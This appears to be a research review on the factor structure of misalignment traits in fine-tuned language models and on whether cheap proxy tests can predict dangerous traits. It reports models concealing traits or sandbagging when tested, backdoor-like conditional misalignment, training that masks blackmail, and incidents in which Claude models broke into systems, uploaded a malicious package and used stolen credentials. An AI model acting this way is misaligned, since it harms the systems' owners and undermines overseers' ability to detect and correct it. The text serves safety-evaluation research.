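Researchers compare factors from two models with Tucker's congruence coefficient. If a and b are the loadings of the same traits on the two factors, then

φ = Σ a_i · b_i / √(Σ a_i² · Σ b_i²)

By convention, a φ of 0.85 to 0.94 means the factors are similar, and 0.95 or more means they are the same. Unlike a correlation, φ does not subtract the average loading, so it can be high just because all the loadings are positive. If four traits load at 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in one model and at 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 in another, the order is reversed, but φ is 0.87.

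### Three factors in trained and prompted models

Hunter and colleagues factor-analysed 19 of their 24 traits, leaving out five that they did not consider aspects of personality, including compliance with harmful requests. Each row of the data was one successful attempt to induce a trait or its opposite, which gave 89 rows for Qwen3.5-9B, 75 for its base model and 73 for Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Parallel analysis suggested three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but Hunter and colleagues used three for every model. The three factors account for about half the variance. The factor names in this table are only for convenience, and the loadings are averages over the three models.

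| Factor | Traits and loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk-taking 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, acquiring resources 0.51 |
| Kindness | Agreeableness 0.88, care for the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, care for animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
| Honesty | Honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

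The grandiosity factor alone implies a correlation of about 0.73 × 0.81, or 0.59, between sycophancy and power-seeking. Self-preservation, by contrast, has a loading of only −0.07 on the factor it fits best, so these factors would poorly predict increases in it. Training for harmless traits raised self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait.

Each model's factors closely matched the average of the other two models' factors, with a congruence of at least 0.92. When Hunter and colleagues shuffled the scores, 95% of the congruence values were below 0.58. The factors are therefore not random, but some of the agreement could come from the experimental setup, because all three models received the same demonstrations and test questions, the same judge scored them, and two of the three share their pretraining.

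The factors also partly reflect prompting, since 86 of the 237 rows came from models that Hunter and colleagues had only prompted. When they kept just the supervised fine-tunes towards each trait, parallel analysis supported only one or two factors. But that left 14 to 18 rows per model, so fine-tuning may have fewer dimensions, or the sample may have been too small to reveal more.

### Different rows, different factors

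Other studies have looked for dimensions in quite different data. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of agents at work. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) analysed refusals of harmful requests. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured the internal activity of models as they played different characters. Domingues and colleagues measured the dimensionality of shifts in their EMERGE battery.

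| Study | Each row is | Each column is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and colleagues | A trained or prompted version of one model | One of 19 traits | Three factors, about half the variance |
| Domingues and colleagues | One of 8 models fine-tuned on one of 13 datasets | One of 8 kinds of misbehaviour | First component 77.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | One of 80 models | A feature of an agent's actions or language | Two action factors (78%), four language factors (71%) |
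| Zhang and colleagues | One of 61 configurations of 16 models | A harmful prompt | One dominant factor |
| Lu and colleagues | A role played by one model | A part of its internal activity | 4 to 19 components for 70% |

Domingues and colleagues summarise the eigenvalues with an effective dimensionality, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance, and 8 if eight components account for equal shares. For the three traits that correlate at 0.6, it is 9 / 5.16, or 1.74. EMERGE's eight behaviours have an effective dimensionality of 1.63, compared with 7.38 after shuffling. Every behaviour contributes positively to the first component. Deception dominates the second component, which accounts for 9.8% of the variance, and help with CBRN weapons dominates the third, which accounts for 4.1%.

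Zhao and colleagues reduced 318 features of agents' behaviour to 79 that were stable, consistent across tasks and different between models. They named the two action factors "planful" and "deliberate", and the four language factors "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist". The action factors hardly changed when they left out any one of twelve kinds of task (congruence of at least 0.97), but the number of language factors varied from three to six. Newer models scored much lower on "responsible" (r = −0.68 with release date), which measures polite and collaborative wording. These factors describe how separately developed models differ, so they don't show how fine-tuning would change any one of them.

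Zhang and colleagues found that configurations that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused others too. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest on their main set of prompts, but only 3.31 times on another, barely above their cutoff of 3. The 61 configurations were also far from independent, because they included up to four sampling settings of each model, and these settings made almost no difference to its estimated safety. A single factor here means that refusal is fairly general across topics, not that refusal, deception and power-seeking form one dimension.

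### One general misalignment dimension or several?

EMERGE contains the strongest evidence for one general dimension. Across its 104 variants, the misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions correlates at 0.84 with the average shift in the eight behaviours. Other studies are consistent with this. Lulla and colleagues found that training for any one Dark Triad trait raised all three. Nghiem and colleagues found that one combination of seven internal trait directions explained most of the variation between runs.

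EMERGE's large first component probably reflects how susceptible each model is to bad training data, because subtracting each dataset's average doesn't remove the differences between models. For example, hallucination and abusive content correlate at 0.97 across the eight models' average shifts. This correlation doesn't show that the datasets that raise hallucination in a given model also raise abusive content in that model.

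Several results support separate dimensions. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of variants with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two variants differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. The rate explained 76% to 79% of the variation in abusive content, hallucination and anti-human sentiment, but only 28% of the variation in deception. Some of the differences within pairs may arise because an eight-question test is coarse, since many of the matching pairs probably had a rate of zero.

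Hunter and colleagues also found that antisocial traits don't all rise together. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43 standard deviations, but training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Training for narcissism left spitefulness almost unchanged (−0.05). Psychologists often treat such traits in people as expressions of one "dark" factor.

Dimensions that account for little of the variation can matter in practice too. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed many more dangerous checkpoints when it used only the main combination of trait directions than when it used all seven.

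The two views are compatible, because there can be a general dimension with more specific ones beneath it. Hunter and colleagues' varimax factors can't show whether there is one, because varimax forces factors to be uncorrelated and spreads any general dimension across them. An oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate, would show whether grandiosity, unkindness and dishonesty tend to rise together. EMERGE's battery also contains only faults, while Hunter and colleagues' battery also includes traits that aren't faults.

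For now, one overall rate seems enough to estimate how strongly bad training data has affected a model, but not to rule out a rise in deception.

### How a study's design can create or hide factors

With few variants and many traits, some structure will appear even if the traits are unrelated. Eight variants measured on 24 unrelated traits can produce at most seven non-zero eigenvalues. With 16 variants and 19 unrelated traits, the largest eigenvalue would typically be almost 4, or about a fifth of the variance. Domingues and colleagues pooled their datasets because analysing each one separately would have meant estimating 28 correlations from eight models.

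Noise can also hide a real factor. Zhang and colleagues simulated refusals that depended on a single factor. The first component explained only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, but 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. A small first component may therefore reflect noisy scores rather than separate traits.

Researchers also choose which traits to measure. If the three traits in the worked example were three wordings of one sycophancy test, the eigenvalues would be the same, but the factor would only be sycophancy. Something similar probably happened with the "planful" factor for agents. Zhao and colleagues counted how often an agent planned in the early, middle and late parts of a task, and how often it planned after each other kind of step. That many measures of planning would almost certainly form a factor.

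The factors also depend on which variants are included. A group of variants trained on a villainous character could create a factor by itself, just as uncensored models can dominate the correlations in a public sample. The number of factors may not be stable either, since Hunter and colleagues found six in an earlier version of their experiment that used different traits and an older model.

A factor that affects every trait may also reflect lost capability, a habit of agreeing with statements, or a judge's general impression. Researchers can check by adding capability, refusal rate and response length as extra columns in the analysis. If capability loads heavily on a supposed misalignment factor, the factor needs another interpretation. In EMERGE, changes in capability correlate only weakly with shifts in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination (−0.04 to −0.27), so lost capability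 is unlikely to explain most of the first component.

Language models can exaggerate a general factor when they answer questionnaires. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and asked the models to answer four workplace questionnaires as those employees. On average, a general factor accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the questions' shared variance in the models' answers than in real employees' answers.

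### Checking congruence against chance

The order and signs of factors are arbitrary, so researchers have to match the factors in one model to those in another. Three factors can be paired in six ways, and each factor can have its signs reversed. Choosing the best match raises the congruence even between unrelated solutions.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how much congruence arises by chance. They randomly reassigned the models' loadings to different questions and recalculated the congruence with the employees' factors, repeating this 500 times. If the real matches are no better than these random ones, a high congruence is weak evidence that the models' factors resemble the employees'.

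| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average by chance | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 30 |

The work-engagement questionnaire had the higher congruence but the weaker evidence. Seven models are missing from the work-performance row because their factor analysis did not produce a usable solution.

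Hunter and colleagues instead shuffled each trait's scores between versions of a model, which destroys the correlations, and then reran the factor analysis. This tests whether the agreement could arise even if the traits were unrelated. Reassigning the loadings to different traits keeps their sizes, so it also tests whether the agreement arises just because most loadings are positive. In the earlier example with the reversed order, the average congruence over all possible reassignments is 0.94, so the observed 0.87 is worse than chance.

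### Why a factor is not a cause

A factor summarises which traits vary together, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model corresponds to it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that a general factor can appear without a single common cause. Suppose fine-tuning changes 1,000 independent internal features by random amounts, and each trait's shift is the sum of the changes in a random 60% of them. Any two traits then share about 60% of their features and correlate at about 0.6. Three such traits have eigenvalues of roughly 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, as in the worked example, although no single feature accounts for the correlations.

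The cause could also be outside the model, in demonstrations that show several traits at once.

To test whether a proposed dimension is an internal cause of behaviour, researchers have to change it and observe the effect. Lu and colleagues first asked three models to play 275 roles. In each model, the leading component of internal activity separated roles close to the usual AI assistant, such as evaluator and consultant, from fantastical ones, such as ghost and bard. When the researchers pushed activity away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to take on other identities completely. Keeping it within a normal range reduced harmful or bizarre responses without reducing capability. These experiments show that the component affects behaviour, which could not be established just by identifying it.

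The factors in Hunter and colleagues' data have much less evidence of this kind. In their earlier experiment, they looked for the six behavioural factors in the internal activity of 24 fine-tuned models. After they removed the drift common to all the models, traits that should have been opposites were no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68), and only one factor, empathy, reappeared more clearly than expected by chance. That experiment used an older battery and a different model, so it doesn't rule out internal causes for the three newer factors. A direct test would be to strengthen one internal direction and see whether narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy all rise.

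## Can a cheap test stand in for a dangerous trait that is hard to measure?

A link between two traits can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows its cause. If sycophancy and power-seeking usually rise together, developers could use a cheap sycophancy test to flag new variants that may also seek power. Researchers call a test used this way a proxy. Proxies are most attractive for traits that are rare, expensive to test, dangerous to elicit or concealed.

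Severe misbehaviour can be much rarer than mild misbehaviour. *The Shadow Self* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, acting as an agent, had a deception rate of 34% and a blackmail rate of 0.35%. Of the 1,396 test scenarios, 577 triggered no risky behaviour in any of the 21 models. If a model does something once in 10,000 responses, researchers need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Agent tests can also be slow and risky. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Some dangerous tasks would be unethical to test, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends using acceptable tasks that require similar abilities instead. A model that recognises a test may also conceal the trait, making even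 direct measurement unreliable.

### Building and checking a predictor

Researchers can find out whether a proxy works only by measuring the dangerous trait directly in at least some variants. A careful study would follow these steps:

1. Set a limit for the dangerous trait, above which a variant would be unacceptable.
2. Train a calibration set of variants, using several base models, datasets and training methods. Some variants have to show the dangerous trait, because a trait that never varies can't correlate with anything.
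3. Measure both traits in every calibration variant, in an isolated environment.
4. Fit a predictor, such as a straight line relating the cheap score to the dangerous one.
5. Test the predictor on base models and training methods that were not in the calibration set.
6. Compare its errors with those of a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for every variant.

If the dangerous trait can't be measured safely even once, researchers can check the proxy only on similar, safer tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that a proxy should first explain more than, say, 25% of the variation in results on those tasks. A proxy at that threshold has a correlation of 0.5 with the results and leaves 75% of the variation unexplained.

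Companies face the same problem when they want to release a product change without trying it on users. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, treats each past change as one data point and asks whether its effect on a cheap evaluation predicted its effect on users. An evaluation can agree with human ratings of individual responses and still fail to predict a change's effect on users. Schultzberg proves that a proxy can fully account for the outcome within every trial even when changes in the proxy predict nothing about how the outcome changes from one trial to the next.

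The resulting rule gives one of three decisions: release the change, drop it, or run the full test. Schultzberg tried it on 183 headline changes from the news site Upworthy, using an LLM judge's ratings of how clearly each headline described its article as a proxy for how many readers clicked. After a correction for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. A headline's rating would have had to improve by 134 points on a 100-point scale for the change to be released without a full test. The rule therefore sent every change to a full test, as intended when a proxy is this weak.

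A calibration set can also make a proxy look better than it is. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change where the evaluation and the outcome are unrelated within each class but have a correlation of 0.9 when the two are pooled. A rule designed for a 5% error rate led to wrong releases 10.6% of the time when applied to one of these classes. Small samples also cause errors. Few trait studies have 200 independent variants, and even with 200 past changes and a true correlation of about 0.77, 13% of the fitted rules in simulations exceeded their 5% error target.

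### What a correlation is worth

Suppose both scores are standardised and jointly normal, with correlation r. A variant that scores x standard deviations above average on the cheap test then has an expected score of r · x on the dangerous trait, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) around that value.

If a cheap test correlates at 0.7 with a dangerous trait, a variant that scores 2 standard deviations above average on the test should be about 1.4 above average on the trait. The standard deviation around that estimate is √0.51, or about 0.71, so the 95% range runs from about 0, which is average, to 2.8, which is higher than nearly all other variants.

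The last column of the table below adapts Schultzberg's rule to traits. A variant counts as cleared if there is at most a 5% chance that its dangerous trait is more than 1 standard deviation above average.

| Correlation | Variation explained | Expected dangerous score when the cheap score is 2 | 95% range | Variants cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.6 | −1.3 to 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.0 | −0.7 to 2.7 | 20% |
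| 0.7 | 49% | 1.4 | 0.0 to 2.8 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 62% |

In fact, 84% of variants are below that limit, so many acceptable variants still need a direct test even when the correlation is 0.9.

Measurement noise in either test lowers the correlation and widens the range of the prediction. Assuming a normal distribution is also optimistic for a dangerous trait. If most variants never show the trait and a few show it often, the average prediction error is a poor guide to the error for those few.

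### A short misalignment test and eight behaviours

EMERGE directly compares a short test, Betley and colleagues' eight questions, with a more detailed one. The misalignment rate on the eight questions correlates with the average shift in EMERGE's behaviours (0.84), but it explains only 28% of the variation in deception. Among pairs of variants with identical misalignment rates, 68% differ by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

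The rate was also a poor guide to sycophancy, explaining 43% of its variation. Domingues and colleagues found that when two models had identical rates, the trait on which they differed most typically differed by 0.28, four times what the choice of prompts alone would produce. In pairs where this difference exceeded 0.20, the trait was deception 63% of the time.

The short test missed the effect of training on incorrect mathematics, which raised deception by 0.31 but gave an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions. The test also put some datasets in the wrong order. Incorrect financial advice had a higher rate (0.18) than hallucinated answers (0.08), although the hallucination data caused more than twice the overall shift.

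Asking more questions of the same kind helped only slightly. A set of 56 questions correlated at 0.90 with the average shift but left 36% of the variation in the behaviour profiles unexplained, compared with 41% for eight questions. A quick test for deception probably needs to include questions about deception.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the short test. Domingues and colleagues never ran the test on the starting models, so they compared a rate after fine-tuning with a change caused by fine-tuning. But the short test used the same judges and variants as the longer battery, which made prediction easier than it would be for a dangerous trait in a new model family.

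A good overall proxy can miss an important trait. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 24 finished models on 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios. The first component accounted for 60% of the variance, and they suggest that future evaluations could use a few well-chosen behaviours as proxies for the rest. But self-preservation had a loading of only −0.11 on this component, which therefore explained about 1% of the variation in self-preservation. The component also correlated at 0.72 with general capability, and the 24 models are not variants of one base model. Still, self-preservation was also an exception in Hunter and colleagues' factor analysis, so other traits are unlikely to predict it well.

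### Forecasting the side effects of training

Before running a fine-tune, a developer might want to know how it will change a dangerous trait. Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. They correlated each forecast with the measured spillover across all pairs of target trait and measured trait.

| Basis of the forecast | Spearman correlation |
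|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the target trait | 0.58 |
| Drift, the average effect of training for other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Neutral fine-tuning | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction of its own changes | 0.24 |
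| The reverse experiment | 0.18 |

System prompts require no training, but drift did equally well without using any information about the target trait. Much of the better forecasts' success may therefore come from some traits rising or falling after almost any fine-tuning. A forecast of a particular side effect should beat drift before anyone relies on it.

Giving a model eight examples in its prompt worked well as a proxy for Qwen3.5-9B-Base (0.67) but poorly for the assistant made from it (0.16), so a proxy that works on one model can fail on a closely related one.

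Claude Opus 5.5 made its predictions from the test questions and rubrics, without seeing the results. Hunter and colleagues gave it various theories of how training generalises, but none clearly improved on letting it choose its own method. Claude also made forecasts from published correlations between human personality traits. These were reasonably good for spillover onto narcissism and power-seeking (0.49 to 0.71 for a group of four traits) but slightly worse than chance for self-preservation (−0.14). They also missed some large effects. For example, training for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations, whereas the forecast was roughly zero.

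The reverse experiment would be especially convenient for safety research, because developers could train an isolated model to be power-seeking, see which harmless traits changed, and then be careful when training for those traits. But this hardly works for supervised fine-tuning. Floor and ceiling effects can't be the main reason, because Hunter and colleagues excluded cases where these effects could have hidden a shift.

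The reverse experiment gave a much better result for GRPO (0.56), and only the same training on other models did better (0.63). Perhaps the lack of written demonstrations to copy explains the difference, but Hunter and colleagues did not test this. They recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, even when its purpose is harmless.

### Estimating rare behaviour without a proxy

Some recent methods use less compute to measure a rare behaviour directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why one response per request is not enough. They gave five assistants 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

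To avoid sampling so many responses, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful responses become common, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the change. If p(x) is the probability of response x in the original model and q(x) its probability in the unsafe version, the estimated rate from k samples is

(1 / k) · Σ h(x) · p(x) / q(x)

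where h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 100 of 500 samples are harmful, and that each is 2,000 times less likely in the original model. The estimate is 100 / (500 × 2,000), or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have found nothing.

The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it also worked for sycophancy and hallucination. But it requires access to the model's internal activity and response probabilities. A small sample will also probably miss any kind of harm that the original model can produce but the unsafe version almost never does. Harmlessly rewording a request could also change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so Angell and colleagues fit a statistical distribution to many requests to predict the average and worst risk on new ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025)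 takes a related approach, extrapolating from small test sets to the scale of real use.

Other methods relax some of these requirements. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains the unsafe version without examples of the rare behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only a model's responses, and estimates the probability of severe resource consumption with as few as 200 evaluations. This estimate applies to prompts that the method generates, which may differ from what users ask.

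None of these methods predicts one trait from another. They need a test in which the dangerous behaviour can occur, so they help when the behaviour is rare, but not when it is concealed or when the test is too dangerous to run.

### When a proxy fails

A new training method can change which traits move together. For example, a proxy calibrated on supervised fine-tuning may be unreliable for GRPO because the two produce different spillover. Medicine has long had this problem with measurements that stand in for survival. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) describes the history of failures of these measurements as notorious and explains that a substitute works only if the treatment changes the risk through a mechanism that the substitute captures. Similarly, fine-tuning might raise power-seeking without raising sycophancy, in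 which case a sycophancy test would miss the change.

The correlation also depends on how much the variants differ. Suppose a proxy correlates at 0.7 with the dangerous trait in a calibration set that includes some very misaligned variants. A developer may be choosing between carefully fine-tuned variants that differ only half as much on the proxy. If the relation and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation among those variants is only about 0.44. EMERGE shows a similar weakness. Variants with equal rates on the short test differed most in their behaviour when those rates were low or moderate, as they were in 86 of the 104 variants.

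Training against the cheap test can destroy its relation to the dangerous trait. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a correlation in one population does not establish that maximising a proxy will maximise the target. If training lowers the test score by 2 standard deviations and leaves the dangerous trait unchanged, a prediction based on a correlation of 0.7 will wrongly put the trait 1.4 standard deviations lower. Choosing between finished variants is less risky. With the same correlation, the variant that scores lowest out of 100 would typically be 2.5 standard deviations below average on the test and about 1.8 below average on the dangerous trait, as long as the relation still holds for such extreme scores.

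Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios similar to the blackmail test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. They warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that identifying such a divergence between the proxy and the target requires an independent measurement of the target.

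A model may also behave normally on the test and badly only in certain situations. *Conditional misalignment* describes GPT-4o variants trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22% for the variants trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for those trained on 90%. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

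The opposite problem occurs when a model holds back the ability being tested. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* that one instruction lowered seven models' accuracy on hazardous questions by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points but barely changed their accuracy on harmless ones. A general ability test would have missed this drop. A model can also behave differently during a test even if it has no secret plan. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), a single sentence disclosing the test made all 20 models less willing to start a war.

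Whether a model misbehaves also depends on its circumstances. Qi and colleagues gave models a permitted tool and a risky one that they were warned not to use. Models used the risky tool more when the permitted tool failed permanently rather than temporarily, in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario. Raising the stakes had mixed effects. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) also reports that making a forbidden shortcut more useful increased violations more than dramatic wording did. A proxy test in which the honest approach always works may therefore miss the behaviour, however threatening its prompts are.

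### Early warning or clearance?

The main argument for proxies is that they help a developer decide where to spend a limited testing budget. Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants, and their scores on the cheap test and the dangerous trait are normally distributed and correlate at 0.7. About 23 variants will be more than 2 standard deviations above the mean on the dangerous trait. Testing 100 variants at random for the trait would find about two of them. Testing the 100 with the highest scores on the cheap test would find about 16. Most of the flagged variants would be false alarms, but each would require only one extra test.

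The same example shows the danger of using a cheap test to clear variants as safe, since about seven of the 23 dangerous variants would be among the 900 that nobody tested directly. This assumes the correlation still holds, which is least certain for a variant made with a new method or trained to pass the test. Even a weak correlation can justify looking more closely at a variant that scores badly, but skipping the direct test for one that scores well requires a strong correlation that applies to that variant.

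Developers already use general tests as part of the argument that a model is safe. Anthropic, for example, cited its alignment audits of new models as evidence that the models were unlikely to sabotage its work. These audits cover far more behaviours than a single cheap test, but they can still miss how severe a problem is.

The four security incidents are a real example. Anthropic had already reported milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models, including a business test in which Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing after calling it unethical. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, 15 systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits.

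Anthropic later built tests that closely resembled the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on tests of the related milder behaviours. This suggests that testing could have given a warning, but Anthropic knew which behaviours to test only after the incidents.

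If a developer uses a proxy to decide which variants get a full test, the developer will stop learning about the variants that pass the proxy. The relation between the proxy and the trait could break down among those variants without affecting the developer's data. Schultzberg recommends also giving the full test to a random sample of them. That sample has to be fairly large, because even if 50 randomly chosen variants all turn out to be safe, up to about 6% of the variants that passed could still be dangerous.
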